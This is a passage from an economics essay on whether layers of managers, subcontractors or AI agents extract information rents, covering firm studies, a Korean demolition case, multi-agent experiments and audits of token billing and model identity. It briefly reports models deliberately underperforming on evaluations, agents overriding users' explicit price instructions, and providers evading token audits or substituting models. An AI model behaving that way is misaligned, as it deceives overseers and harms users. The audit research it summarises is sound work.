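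The effects in the table are in standard deviations. For example, −0.61 means that a firm one standard deviation higher on that measure grew 0.61 standard deviations more slowly, allowing for the other factors in the model. Asterisks mark statistically significant results.

| Bureaucratic cost | Stand-in | Effect on growth | Effect on profitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees feel detached from the firm's purpose | Unit labour cost | −0.14 | −0.09 |
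| Senior managers are insulated from outside pressure | Officers' tenure and the company's age | −0.61* | −0.46 |
| Pay rewards rank more than merit | R&D spending as a share of sales | −0.06 | −0.37* |
| Messages get distorted between layers | Number of hierarchical levels | +0.09 | −0.16 |

The last row matters most for theories of long hierarchies, and neither of its effects is statistically significant. Dropping the weakest relationships from the model changes the effect of levels on profitability to −0.18, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.47 to +0.10. Extra levels might therefore do no harm, or more harm than anything else in the table except insulated managers. Canbäck and his co-authors suggest that the inconclusive result may agree with Mookherjee and Reichelstein, who showed that a hierarchy can grow without limit under the right contracts. But such an imprecise estimate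 would be compatible with most theories.

Bureaucratic costs rise with firm size in these data, yet large firms don't perform clearly worse than smaller ones. Canbäck and colleagues attribute this to economies of scale, which raise profitability (an effect of 0.48), and to firms' ability to limit the damage through good governance, autonomous divisions and a narrow range of activities.

Some of the study's proxies are doubtful. It measures economies of scale by multiplying a firm's fixed costs by their share of its total costs, so large firms score higher almost automatically. R&D is a strange measure of weak incentives. Accountants also usually deduct R&D from profit in the year the firm spends it, so part of the −0.37 may result from accounting. None of the proxies measures managers' rents, so the study can't separate them from other costs of size.

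### Profits in firms with more layers

Ewens and Giroud (2025), in *Corporate Hierarchy*, studied a much larger group of firms. They used the online résumés of nearly seven million employees to estimate the number of layers in 3,128 US public firms between 2016 and 2023. If people in a firm often move from one job to another but seldom move back, the second job probably ranks higher. Ewens and Giroud put jobs that they couldn't clearly rank against each other in the same layer. The average firm has 9.5 layers.

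Ewens and Giroud compare firms in the same industry and year with similar assets. They estimate that a firm with twice as many layers has a return on assets about 1.6 percentage points higher. It also has extra selling and administrative spending equal to about 5.6% of its assets, and its revenue per employee is lower by about a fifth of the sample average.

This result doesn't rule out that long hierarchies reduce profits, because firms may add tiers only for more profitable work. Suppose an extra tier lowers a firm's profit margin by 5 percentage points, and firms add one only for work with margins 10 points higher. Firms with the extra tier would then have margins 5 points higher than other firms, even though the tier itself lowered them. Ewens and Giroud warn that their results are correlations, and that changes in hierarchy unrelated to a firm's circumstances are hard to find. For example,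 they found that pharmaceutical firms increased their layers by roughly 3 to 4% relative to other firms after the Covid-19 pandemic began, when they faced both a new scientific problem and a surge in expected demand.

The higher overheads don't show rents either. Specialists who earn no rent still draw salaries, and most of the loss from compounding comes from tasks left undone, which don't appear in any company's accounts. Some of these layers may also not be levels of management. An engineer can be promoted several times without managing anyone, so a firm with ten layers counted this way may have far fewer links between its owner and its workers.

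### The flattening of large American firms

*The Flattening Firm* (Rajan and Wulf, 2003) uses data on actual reporting lines, though only near the top of each firm. The data come from a pay survey by the consulting firm Hewitt Associates, which covered more than 300 large US firms between 1986 and 1998. The table shows the 51 firms that took part every year.

| | 1986 | 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Managers reporting directly to the chief executive | 4.4 | 8.2 |
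| Positions between the chief executive and a division head | 1.58 | 1.18 |
| Division heads reporting directly to the chief executive | 5% | 31% |
| Employees in an average division | about 6,000 | about 4,700 |

In the full sample, the number of managers reporting directly to the chief executive rose less, from about 4.5 to 6.8. Growth can't explain the change, because the 51 firms shrank from an average of 86,000 employees to 74,000. Excluding firms that had made large acquisitions made no difference. New or newly important posts, such as chief information officer and head of human resources, accounted for only about 0.45 of the 3.8 additional managers. Firms also removed intermediaries, which explains part of the change. The number of firms with a chief operating officer, who usually stands between the chief executive and everyone else, fell by about a fifth.

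Rajan and Wulf discuss three reasons why firms might have removed tiers: tougher competition, pressure from investors and better information technology. They test only the second, and call their measures crude. If chief executives had been hiring useless middle managers, firms under more pressure from investors should have had fewer tiers, and firms with more tiers should have had lower market values relative to their book values. They find little sign of either, but concede that their tests would also find nothing if every firm had removed its useless tiers promptly.

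Competition is the explanation closest to McAfee and McMillan's argument. In a 2010 article on trade liberalization, Guadalupe and Wulf found that firms flattened their hierarchies when competition increased. McAfee and McMillan would predict this, but competition also makes slow decisions more expensive, so a firm might remove a tier to decide faster, whether or not the managers in it earned rents.

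Pay data are slightly closer to a measure of rents. In the running example, if the principal removes the upper of two managers, the remaining manager expects four times as much for the same job. Rajan and Wulf found a difference in the same direction among division heads, whose salary and bonus were about 13% lower for each extra position between them and the chief executive, holding firm and division size constant. Pay also rose when the same post moved closer to the top.

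They suggest that these division heads became more important because fewer intermediaries oversaw their decisions. More of them became officers of the company, and a larger part of their pay depended on long-term results. Higher pay for a more responsible job is not necessarily a rent, and identifying a rent would require knowing what each manager could have earned elsewhere.

### Payments along a subcontracting chain

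Court cases sometimes reveal what each tier paid the next. In June 2021, a building under demolition in the South Korean city of Gwangju collapsed and killed nine people. The main contractor, HDC Hyundai Development, had hired Hansol, which passed the work to a second firm, Baeksol. According to trial testimony reported in Asia Business Daily's *Gwangju Collapse Disaster*, Hansol's contract was worth 5 billion won, and Baeksol did the work for about 900 million.

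*No more manmade accidents* reports that the price per 3.3 square metres fell from 280,000 won to 40,000. According to testimony, Baeksol was to pay 6,800 won of that to a company connected to Hansol's chief executive and 5,000 back to the chief executive in cash, leaving 28,200 won, about a tenth of the original price. The unit prices and the contract totals don't match exactly, but on either set of figures Hansol passed on less than a fifth of what it received.

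A manager in the running example passes on half. However, the difference should not all be counted as information rent. Hansol may have had its own costs, such as equipment or waste disposal, and the cash payments were kickbacks. The original price may not have been competitive either. Asia Business Daily's *Broker Former Executive of 'Hakdong Disaster' Union, Prison Sentence Reduced* describes bid-rigging through four brokers, in which participants took shares of the money without doing any construction. The case is also unrepresentative, because these payments became public only after a building fell on people.

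Still, the Gwangju case shows a kind of damage that the running example leaves out. In that example, a worker who is offered too little refuses, and the task goes undone. Baeksol instead accepted the low price and used unsafe methods to cut its costs. Asia Business Daily's *9 Dead in 'Gwangju Collapse Accident'* reports that the government inquiry blamed illegal subcontracting and the cost cuts it led to, along with negligence on the site. When the principal can't check how a job is done, margins taken along the chain may reduce the quality of the work rather than the number of jobs completed.

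Research on ordinary construction projects can have the opposite weakness, covering typical firms but lacking payment data. The British study *Are Tier-one Contractors Making their Money out of Wasteful Procurement Arrangements?* rests on interviews with three senior consultants and three senior people at large contractors. Six interviews may show how insiders think contractors make their money, but they can't establish the size of the margin at each tier.

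### AI adoption and management layers

Several recent studies examine whether firms that adopt AI need fewer managers. Ewens and Giroud measured adoption by the share of a firm's job advertisements that involved AI, using data on 1,491 firms. Their estimate implies that a firm whose share rose by ten percentage points would lose about 6% of its layers, or roughly half a layer if it had ten. The result is significant only at the 10% level. The data had little variation in the number of layers, since only 18% of the firms in their full sample changed that number between 2016 and 2023.

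Another study of résumés had similar results. TechTarget reports that it found firms using AI had a larger share of entry-level employees and fewer people in middle management or senior positions. One of the researchers, Alex Xi He, attributed this to better predictions, which let junior employees make more decisions. That study predates generative AI, and Ewens and Giroud's data end only about a year after the release of ChatGPT.

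Generative AI may have a different effect. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) use data through 2025 on 65 million workers at more than 280,000 US firms to test whether adopting generative AI reduces demand for junior workers. They track seniority rather than tiers. A firm that hires fewer juniors but keeps their supervisors has the same number of tiers as before, with fewer people under each manager.

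*Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) predicts this pattern for the early stages of adoption. In its model, the number of workers per expert first falls and later rises as the technology improves. It falls at first because either AI replaces some workers or less skilled workers pass more problems up to experts. A firm that removed its experts too early would have nobody to handle those problems.

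The press has often reported that companies are cutting middle managers because of AI, but in June Fortune (2026) described the trend as "far from mainstream" and concentrated among companies with advanced digital systems. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) warns against treating such reports as causal evidence, since restructuring, the state of the economy or other technologies could also explain the cuts. Even a clear causal effect would be little evidence about rents, because if AI lets workers solve problems they used to refer to specialists, a firm needs fewer tiers of specialists whether or not those specialists earned more than they could elsewhere.

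### What a clean test would need

To measure the effect of an extra tier, researchers would need chains whose depth differs for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the work. A legal limit on subcontracting could create such differences if it applied only to contracts above a certain value. Jobs just above and just below the threshold should be about equally difficult, so a difference in their results would probably come from the extra tier. Builders would have to obey the limit, though, and they might not. South Korean law already banned most re-subcontracting when Hansol passed its contract on to Baeksol.

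Researchers would also need to know the payment at every link and, if possible, the cost of doing the work. A list of market prices wouldn't be enough, because a subcontractor may quote different contractors different prices for the same project.

Such data could help distinguish between the rival theories. If the manager had been adding a rent, removing that tier should raise both the worker's price and the number of finished tasks. If the manager had mainly been garbling instructions, the work should improve even if the worker's price stays the same. If the manager had been supplying expertise, the work should get worse or cost more to do.

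The most useful data would show which managers could bear a loss and had signed before collecting quotes from the tier below. A principal can charge these managers in advance for their expected rents, so removing them should save the principal little. Removing a manager who can't bear a loss, or who signs only after seeing the quotes, should save much more. Explanations based on garbled instructions or useful expertise give no reason to expect this difference.

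## Which conditions hold in chains of AI agents

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to plan and carry out a task. Agents often hand parts of their work to other agents, which may pass it on again. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that the economics of delegation applies to these systems, because an agent can know things and take actions that whoever gave it the task cannot see. But hidden information alone doesn't produce a rent. A tier earns a rent that the tier above cannot take back only if four conditions hold:

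- The tier knows something that the tier above does not.
- Somebody gains if the tier keeps this to itself.
- Whoever gains can keep the payment or budget that is left over.
- The tier above cannot charge for the position in advance.

McAfee and McMillan's manager meets all four. Whether a chain of AI agents does depends mostly on who owns the agents.

### Agents that work for one owner

Agents usually lack some of each other's information, if only because they see different things. In *SearchSwarm* (2026), a system for long research tasks, the main agent writes a brief for a sub-agent, which searches the web and returns a report. The main agent cannot observe the steps in between, even if both agents are copies of one model.

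In a chain of AI agents, usually no one gains from the secrecy. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, point out that an AI agent has no interests of its own, so incentive pay, the usual remedy, has no effect on it. Suppose the task in the running example costs between 0 and 1 in computing time, and every agent faithfully serves the same owner. A sub-agent that expects the task to cost 0.3 reports 0.3, and any unspent budget returns to the owner. The owner gets every task done and expects 1/2, twice what it could get from a worker with a private cost. Hand-off costs add up from tier to tier rather than multiplying, so if each hand-off uses up 0.01, ten of them reduce the owner's expected gain to 0.4.

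Agents may not be this faithful. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) says that most present-day agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but it cites experiments in which models deliberately underperformed on evaluations. An agent can also take a rent in a form other than money. If its training rewarded only the quality of its own part of the work, it might ask for more computing time than the task needed and use the excess to polish that part.

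Whether such rents compound depends on whether the agents share a goal. If all the agents in a chain share a goal that conflicts with the owner's, they have no reason to take margins from each other. The chain then behaves like a single worker with a private cost, and the owner expects 1/4 at any depth. If each agent seeks computing time for itself, a three-link chain could leave the owner with only 1/16, as with human managers. Copies of one model seem more likely to share a goal than models from different developers, but copies still compete if each pursues its own score, and different models can share the goal of getting the owner a good result.

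Using different models can also bring other firms into the chain. An owner who uses another firm's model often pays its developer by the token, a short piece of text that the model reads or writes, so the developer earns more when the model is wordy. The owner can switch models, which limits what the developer can charge. Any rent at this link goes to the developer, regardless of the model's objectives.

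### Agents that work for different owners

Now suppose a customer's agent hires firm B's agent, which hires firm C's agent to do the work. The customer promises 1/2 for the finished task. B's agent does best for B by offering C 1/4, so the customer earns half of what it would by contracting with C directly, as in the two-link chain of human managers. If B's agent were disloyal and passed on the whole 1/2, B would lose its rent and the customer's profit would double. Making agents more loyal to their owners therefore doesn't remove the rents.

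Training agents to be honest wouldn't remove them either, because B's agent only has to make a low offer and not mention what the customer promised, neither of which is a lie.

Tomašev and colleagues describe a chain with this structure, in which the customer has no contract with C, and B may not want to reveal its supplier to its client. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) describes a similar arrangement in finance, where a bank's agent may rely on an outside model, a data provider, a wallet operator and other agents. Third parties may control each of these.

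For information rents, the depth of a chain of agents is the number of contracts between their owners. A job might pass through twenty agents but involve only two such contracts.

| | Copies of one model, one owner | Different models, one owner | Agents of different firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the tier know something the tier above doesn't? | Usually | Usually | Usually |
| Who gains by keeping it secret? | Nobody, if the agents are faithful | Nobody, apart from firms that rent out models | The firm that owns the agent |
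| Who keeps what is left over? | The owner at the top | The owner at the top, after paying for the models | The firm that owns the agent |
| Can the tier above charge in advance? | It has no need to | It has no need to, except perhaps for rented models | Only if the firm can bear a loss and signs early |

The last column assumes that each agent serves its own side well, which may be optimistic. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) examines personal agents that recommend higher prices to users they infer to be wealthy, even when the user explicitly asks them not to. The agent doesn't need any intentions for this to happen, and the seller gets all the extra money. A buyer can normally earn an information rent by hiding how much it would pay, but loses that rent when its agent behaves this way.

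### Losses that nobody pockets

A chain can also fail its principal through plain error. *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (2026) considers a client who delegates to a wealth manager, who delegates to an AI system. The problem here is how the AI system can learn what the client and the manager know, whereas in agency theory it is usually how the principal can learn what the agent knows.

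Darapaneni and colleagues offer a simple model of what gets lost on the way down. If each hand-off, or hop, preserves a share 1 − ε of the principal's intent, the share lost after k hops is

1 − (1 − ε)^k

With ε at 0.03, the chain loses 14.1% of the intent after five hops and 26.3% after ten. This is Williamson's control loss with 1 − ε in place of ā, and it has the same weakness, because Darapaneni and colleagues assume the value of ε without estimating it. The formula contains no price and nobody receives the lost 14.1%, so charging agents in advance would not recover it.

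The two kinds of loss can also differ greatly in size. A chain that loses 3% of the principal's intent at each hop takes 23 hops to lose half of it, whereas in the running example, adding one firm that takes a rent halves the principal's profit.

Designers can limit the harm from errors by narrowing each agent's authority. In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) require permissions to narrow progressively along a chain. An agent that may edit a company's proposals but not its budgets cannot give another agent access to the budgets. Darapaneni and colleagues explain that the loss at any later hop then cannot exceed the scope the principal granted at the first hop.

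Narrower authority doesn't remove a rent, and a rent can even look like good practice. If the customer lets B's agent spend up to 1/2 on a task, and B's agent lets C charge up to 1/4, the spending limit has narrowed as it should, but B keeps the other 1/4 if it is a separate firm.

### How much a message loses along the way

Measured losses of information depend on the model's capability and on whether agents copy the information or transform it. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026) tested chains of six agents passing on briefs, each containing twelve invented facts. Each agent saw only the previous agent's message. With a strong model, at least 97.3% of the facts survived all six hops in each of five message formats. With a small model of 1.5 billion parameters, between 61% and 82% survived.

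If the losses were spread evenly over the six hops, the strong model would lose less than 0.5% per hop and the small one roughly 3% to 8%. The 3% in the formula is therefore closer to what a small model loses, at least when agents only have to copy. But most of the strong model's loss came in the first rewriting of the brief, and later hops added little. A constant ε would therefore overstate the loss from adding tiers to such a chain.

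Agents pass on mistakes as reliably as facts. When Zeng replaced a person's name with a wrong one halfway along chains of the small model, the wrong name reached the end in 83% to 100% of the chains, depending on the format. Zeng detected no damage to the neighbouring facts.

Losses can be far larger when each stage changes the content. Zeng cites *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (2026), which reports that accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), which mainly tested repeated translation, also found more distortion in longer chains. Stricter instructions and less randomness in the model's output reduced the distortion.

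*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) derives a similar decay from a model of imperfect communication. If each hop preserves a fraction γ of a signal, γ^L of it remains after L hops. Intermediate agents help only if they add new evidence, for example by searching for information or running a test.

### What happens when agents or tiers are added

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team. It tested 260 configurations of nine models on six benchmarks, with matched computing budgets. On financial analysis, a team with a central orchestrator, an agent that directs the others, scored 80.8% higher than a single agent because its members could research different questions in parallel.

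On planning tasks set in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. In one example, a single agent needed only to look up a recipe, move the ingredients and craft the item. The team used one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see.

Kim and colleagues report that coordination overhead, relative to a single agent, was 58% for agents that worked independently, 285% for teams with an orchestrator, and 515% for teams that combined an orchestrator with direct messages between members. They also report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under an orchestrator. These two error figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, but the share of failed tasks was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent.

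The orchestrated teams had a single orchestrator above the other agents, so these results are about the number of agents and how they communicate. Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) varied depth itself in *When to Use Subagents*. At a maximum depth of 1, the main agent could create sub-agents, but these could not create their own. The table shows their results with at most four agents, all running the same model.

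| Maximum depth | Research reports: score | Research reports: input tokens | Everyday tasks: score | Everyday tasks: input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 51.5 | 2.8 billion | 53.6 | 189 million |
| 1 | 55.2 | 2.7 billion | 71.8 | 185 million |
| 2 | 54.9 | 3.1 billion | 66.4 | 261 million |
| 3 | 52.2 | 3.0 billion | 63.2 | 272 million |

Allowing more depth lowered the scores on both benchmarks and increased token use on everyday tasks by almost half. The deepest version still scored higher than a single agent. Rents can't explain the decline, because no agent had a separate owner who could keep unspent tokens. Yuan and colleagues suspect that additional agents added coordination work without adding much problem-solving ability. The cap on the number of agents may also have contributed. Four agents can reach a depth of 3 only in a single chain, so greater depth left fewer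 agents working in parallel.

*WebSwarm* (2026) found the opposite for web searches. When sub-agents could delegate further, accuracy rose from 63.5% to 68% on one benchmark, and results improved on two others. Deeper delegation may suit broad searches because an agent can divide a search into topics and then divide each topic again.

Some other comparisons are less informative about depth. *StateAct* (2026) tested flat and nested delegation on computer tasks, but the agents used nested delegation on only 7 of 108 tasks. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) trained agents to choose how deeply to delegate. On one benchmark, the maximum depth averaged 2.9 on tasks that a single agent could also solve, and 4 on tasks that only the recursive agent solved. The agents may have delegated more deeply because those tasks were harder, much as firms may add tiers for more demanding work.

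Delegation can be expensive even with one tier of sub-agents. In *Singularity-Bench* (2026), runs that had to assign at least five tasks to sub-agents cost 1.6 to 1.8 times as much as working alone. In one such run, the main agent used about 28% of its tool calls for coordination and completed 8 full-length tests instead of 21. Adding agents also helps less when they duplicate each other's findings. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) shows how to estimate from a small pilot how many members of a team contribute independent evidence, and whether that number has a ceiling.

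These experiments measure coordination and error. To look for rents, researchers would need to give the agents separate owners, private costs and the right to keep what they don't spend. They could then add a tier and compare the price the worker receives before and after.

### Bonds, escrow and limits on depth

An agent has only the money its owner gives it, so the owner funds any bond it posts. In a chain of agents owned by different firms, as in a chain of human contractors, what matters is therefore whether each firm can bear a loss, and large companies often can. But an owner could recreate limited liability by giving each agent a separate wallet with very little in it and signing contracts that allow claims only against that wallet.

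Tomašev and colleagues propose that an agent should place a stake in escrow, held by a neutral party or program, before it starts work. The client can challenge the result by posting a matching bond, and a panel may then decide who loses money.

A stake like this could stop rents from compounding. Suppose the customer promises B 3/4 for the task and requires a stake of 1/4, which B gets back only if the task is finished. B then gains 3/4 minus C's price if C accepts, and loses 1/4 if C refuses. A manager who pays 1/4 in advance for a promise of 1 faces the same payoffs. B's agent therefore offers C 1/2, and the customer's expected gain is 1/4, the same as with direct contracting.

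For this to work, B must lose its stake whenever C turns down the job, even though nobody has done anything wrong. Tomašev and colleagues seem more concerned with bad work, and want contracts to allow renegotiation after unforeseen events. If B got its stake back whenever C refused, the customer would do worse than with no stake at all, as when a manager pays its fee only after the worker has agreed. They also suggest that an agent that defaults may have to cover any increase in price when the client auctions the task again, which would come closer to the ideal bond.

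The condition on timing may be harder to meet than the one on money. Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to negotiate before they commit. An agent might be able to ask a hundred subcontractors for quotes in seconds, so it could easily know its costs before it signs. The customer then can't charge in advance for what the agent will learn, just as with human contractors, unless the two sides sign a standing contract before anyone knows the costs.

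In *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy*, Baxi (2026) proposes certifying agents at different levels, each with a ceiling on the total penalties an agent can face under its current contracts. An agent that delegates is liable for its sub-agents' violations. The ceiling limits both the damage an unreliable agent can do and the bonds an agent can post. For example, if penalties for unfinished work counted towards a ceiling of 1, an agent could post a bond of 1/4 on at most four tasks at once.

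Reputation may partly replace a bond when a firm has little cash. Under the proposal by Tomašev and colleagues, a damaged record would reduce an agent's future earnings. But this threat works only if the agent would earn rents on future business, and it doesn't return today's rent to the customer.

Existing systems often limit the depth of delegation for technical reasons. *SearchSwarm* allows one level. Yuan and colleagues use the same limit by default to keep their system stable and stop agents from multiplying indefinitely. Baxi's proposal gives a chain the rating of its weakest member, so adding an agent can lower the rating but never raise it.

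Tomašev and colleagues suggest "liability firebreaks" for long chains, which are points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down or stop and ask the human principal for new authority. Firebreaks help establish who is to blame when something goes wrong, but they don't necessarily limit rents, because a firm that accepts liability can still charge a margin. Capping the number of hand-offs doesn't necessarily limit rents either, since even in a chain of two agents, each can belong to a different firm.

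### Longer chains or direct contracts

AI agents might make longer chains affordable. Gong expects them to reduce the cost of finding services, agreeing on standard contracts, making small payments and reconciling records. In the running example, a principal who spends 0.05 to set up a chain can afford at most three links. If agents cut that cost to 0.005, the principal could afford six. The tenfold saving adds only three links because each link still halves the principal's profit. Gong also expects agents to create new supervision and verification costs. Tomašev and colleagues warn that delegating a small, simple task may cost more than the task is worth.

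Competition is a better argument for long chains. Tomašev and colleagues envisage online markets where clients advertise tasks and agents bid for them. Managers who compete for the same worker bid away their own margins, so extra tiers would cost the principal little. But a directory that lets rival managers find the worker probably also lets the principal find it and hire it directly.

That points towards having no chain at all. Human principals need managers partly because one person can deal with only a limited number of people, whereas software can exchange messages with thousands of suppliers. As communication becomes easier, conditions get closer to those assumed by the revelation principle, under which direct contracting does at least as well as any chain.

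Better performance is another reason to use fewer agents. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) finds that single agents do better than teams on questions that need several steps of reasoning, given the same number of thinking tokens. A single agent can use all the available information, while a member of a team may see only what the others pass on. Kim and colleagues also found that using a team tends to make performance worse once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. If that pattern holds, better models will need less delegation for the same tasks.

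A single agent can still have too much to handle. According to the same comparison of single agents and teams, a team may do better when one agent can no longer make good use of a long record. Tomašev and colleagues add that a central orchestrator can become a bottleneck. These are good reasons for an owner to use several tiers of its own agents, which need not add any rents. The owner could have those agents contract directly with each outside supplier. The work would pass through several tiers, but the depth that matters for rents would still be 1.

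Intermediaries will try to prevent this. B has a reason to hide C from the customer, because a customer who could find C might no longer need B. Some intermediaries will also know which suppliers are reliable, or will pay for the damage when a supplier fails, and customers may reasonably prefer to keep paying those intermediaries.

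## What cheap verification can remove

Customers would depend less on such intermediaries if they could check suppliers themselves, and AI makes many kinds of checking cheaper. But in the running example, the worker and the managers earn their rents even though the principal already sees, at no cost, whether the task is finished. A check can remove these rents only if it reveals what the work costs, what the supplier is capable of, or what each tier pays the next, so inspecting the finished work more closely can't remove them.

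### Tests and proofs of the finished work

Mathematics is among the easiest work to check. *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (Radar Digital, 2026) describes a proof in number theory by a team of AI agents at Google DeepMind, guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano. A computer checked the main theorems, so a buyer of such a proof could rely on them without trusting any of the agents. But the proof wouldn't show whether finding it had taken computing time worth 0.1 or 0.45, so its price could still include a rent.

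Checking output does prevent other losses, such as those from the unsafe demolition work in Gwangju. If bad work earned nothing, a supplier offered too little would have to refuse the job, like the worker in the running example. Output checks also make bonds enforceable, since a firm can lose its stake for unfinished work only if someone can show that the work is unfinished.

Cheap verification may also increase competition. Tomašev and colleagues observe that easily verified tasks, such as formally verified code, allow "trustless" delegation, whereas open-ended research needs either a trusted supplier or expensive oversight. A customer who can test the work for almost nothing can buy from an unknown supplier without an intermediary to vouch for it. Rents then fall because the chain is shorter or more suppliers compete, even though nobody has learned what the work costs. Cheap verification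 helps less with tasks such as logo design, where success is a matter of taste.

### How precise a cost check has to be

Suppose the cost of a task is equally likely to be anything from c to c + w, so that w measures how uncertain everyone except the worker is. By the earlier recursion, each link doubles the part of the payment above c. In a chain of n links, every task gets done if

v − c ≥ 2ⁿw

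and the principal then pays c + 2ⁿ⁻¹w for each.

Let v − c be 1. If w is 1/8, a chain of three links gets every task done, and the principal pays c + 1/2. With a fourth link, half of the tasks would go undone. If a check narrows w to 1/16, the chain can have up to four links and still get every task done. The table shows the principal's expected profit.

| Width of the cost range | 1 link | 2 links | 3 links | 4 links | 5 links |
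|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| 1/2 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.031 |
| 1/4 | 0.750 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| 1/8 | 0.875 | 0.750 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| 1/16 | 0.938 | 0.875 | 0.750 | 0.500 | 0.250 |

Halving the range of possible costs raises profit by as much as removing one link (unless only one link is left). The number of links a principal can tolerate therefore grows only with the logarithm of precision. To get every task done through ten links, the parties would have to know the cost to within about a thousandth of the possible gain. With twenty links, they would have to know it to within about a millionth.

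An exact check of the worker's cost removes the limit on tiers. If every tier can see that cost, no manager can claim to need more, and the principal pays only that cost however many tiers there are. A single check at the bottom of the chain is enough if every tier sees the result.

Verification can help even when it is costly and optional. Suppose a principal who contracts directly with the worker can pay k to learn the worker's exact cost. The principal offers a low price to any worker who accepts without a check, and offers to reimburse the others for their verified costs, up to 1 − k. If workers' costs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the best price for unchecked workers is k. With a check that costs 0.1, the principal's expected payoff is 0.41, compared with 0.25 without checks. Checking isn't worthwhile if it costs 1/2 or more.

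It is hard to verify a supplier's cost exactly, because the true cost includes what the supplier could have earned from its next best option. A perfect record of computing time wouldn't show what another customer had offered for the same machines.

### Counting tokens and identifying models

For a supplier that uses a language model, much of the cost is the number of tokens multiplied by the cost per token, which depends on the model. A customer who knows the model can also learn what the supplier is capable of by trying the same model on similar tasks and seeing how many tokens it uses.

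Providers can gain by misreporting both facts. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, point out that the same text can be split into tokens in different ways, so a provider that charges by the token could report "Morocco" as three tokens when the model wrote it as one. They propose giving an independent auditor access to the model's next-token probabilities, which the auditor can use to estimate how many tokens a text should have taken. In their experiments, the auditor detected misreporting after fewer than about 70 outputs, with less than a 5% chance of accusing an honest provider.

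In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the same kind of audit against a provider that adapts its reports to the audit. That provider over-reported its tokens by 50.85% over 1,000 requests without detection. The earlier experiments used simpler ways of misreporting, which probably explains the difference. Hidden reasoning, the text a model writes while working towards an answer, is even harder to audit because providers often charge for it without showing it. Undetected over-reporting averaged as much as 1,469% against an audit designed for hidden reasoning. Hoque and colleagues attribute these failures to the audits' reliance on evidence from the provider.

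Suppose a supplier in a chain reports a cost of 0.6 for a task worth 1, and the audit cannot detect over-reporting of up to 50%. The true cost could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. As an earlier example showed, one manager is enough to lose a quarter of the tasks when costs are spread evenly over that range. An audit that caught any over-reporting above 10% would narrow the range to between about 0.55 and 0.6, which is narrow enough for three links.

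A provider can also report the right number of tokens but use a cheaper model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) trained classifiers to tell the text of several models from that of compressed versions that are cheaper to run. The classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Statistical tests did better on some larger models, but weakened when the provider used the substitute for only a small share of requests.

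More recently, *API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) measured how surprising each response would be if the advertised model had written it, after allowing for settings that an honest provider might have changed. One audit takes 200 requests, less than $0.16 in fees and two to eight minutes on one GPU. When a provider used a substitute for 10% of requests, the audit caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test cases. It never caught the substitute in one of the other three, where the substitute was an older release of the same size. The auditor also has to run its own copy of the advertised model, so the method doesn't work for models whose developers keep their weights (the numbers a model learns in training) secret.

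Some resellers of model access resemble the manager who does none of the task. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied services that claim to resell access to models from companies such as OpenAI and Google, often in countries where the official service is unavailable. Of 24 offerings they audited, 11 failed a test of the model's identity. On medical exam questions, one Google model scored 83.82% through the official service but about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that a failed test suggests that a reseller substituted another model but doesn't prove it.

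A reliable check of both the model and the token count would stop suppliers from charging for inputs they never used, but it wouldn't show how many tokens the task needed. Hoque and colleagues leave out what they call honest over-reasoning, in which the model really does the extra computing. Under such a check, a supplier with a true cost of 0.3 could justify a bill of 0.6 only by wasting 0.3 on computing, which normally gains it nothing. But the waste is profitable if the supplier also owns the computers and earns a margin on their use. And a customer who reimburses whatever the supplier can prove it spent gives the supplier no reason to look for a cheaper method.

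### Seeing what each tier pays

Another option is a shared ledger that shows every payment in the chain, which reveals the managers' margins but not the worker's cost. In the running example, the principal can promise the manager 1/2 on condition that the ledger shows 1/2 going to the worker. The manager then earns no rent. The worker gets the same offer as under direct contracting, so it keeps its own rent, and the principal again expects 1/4. This works with any number of tiers. A manager that does none of the work doesn't need to post a bond, because it no longer chooses the price.

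Some sellers of model access already operate in a similar way. Zhang and colleagues contrast the resellers they studied with documented channels, where customers connect with their own account at the model's developer. These customers can see the developer's price, so an intermediary has to charge openly for its own service. The resellers use their own accounts and don't disclose where they buy access. Of the 17 services the study identified, 11 ran on software that supports further resale, so a customer may not know how many resellers there are between them and the developer.

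A ledger shows only the payments recorded on it. Suppose it shows 1/2 going to the worker, but the worker has secretly agreed to return half of that. Any worker with a cost below 1/4 would accept, and the principal's expected profit falls back to 1/8, as if there were no ledger.

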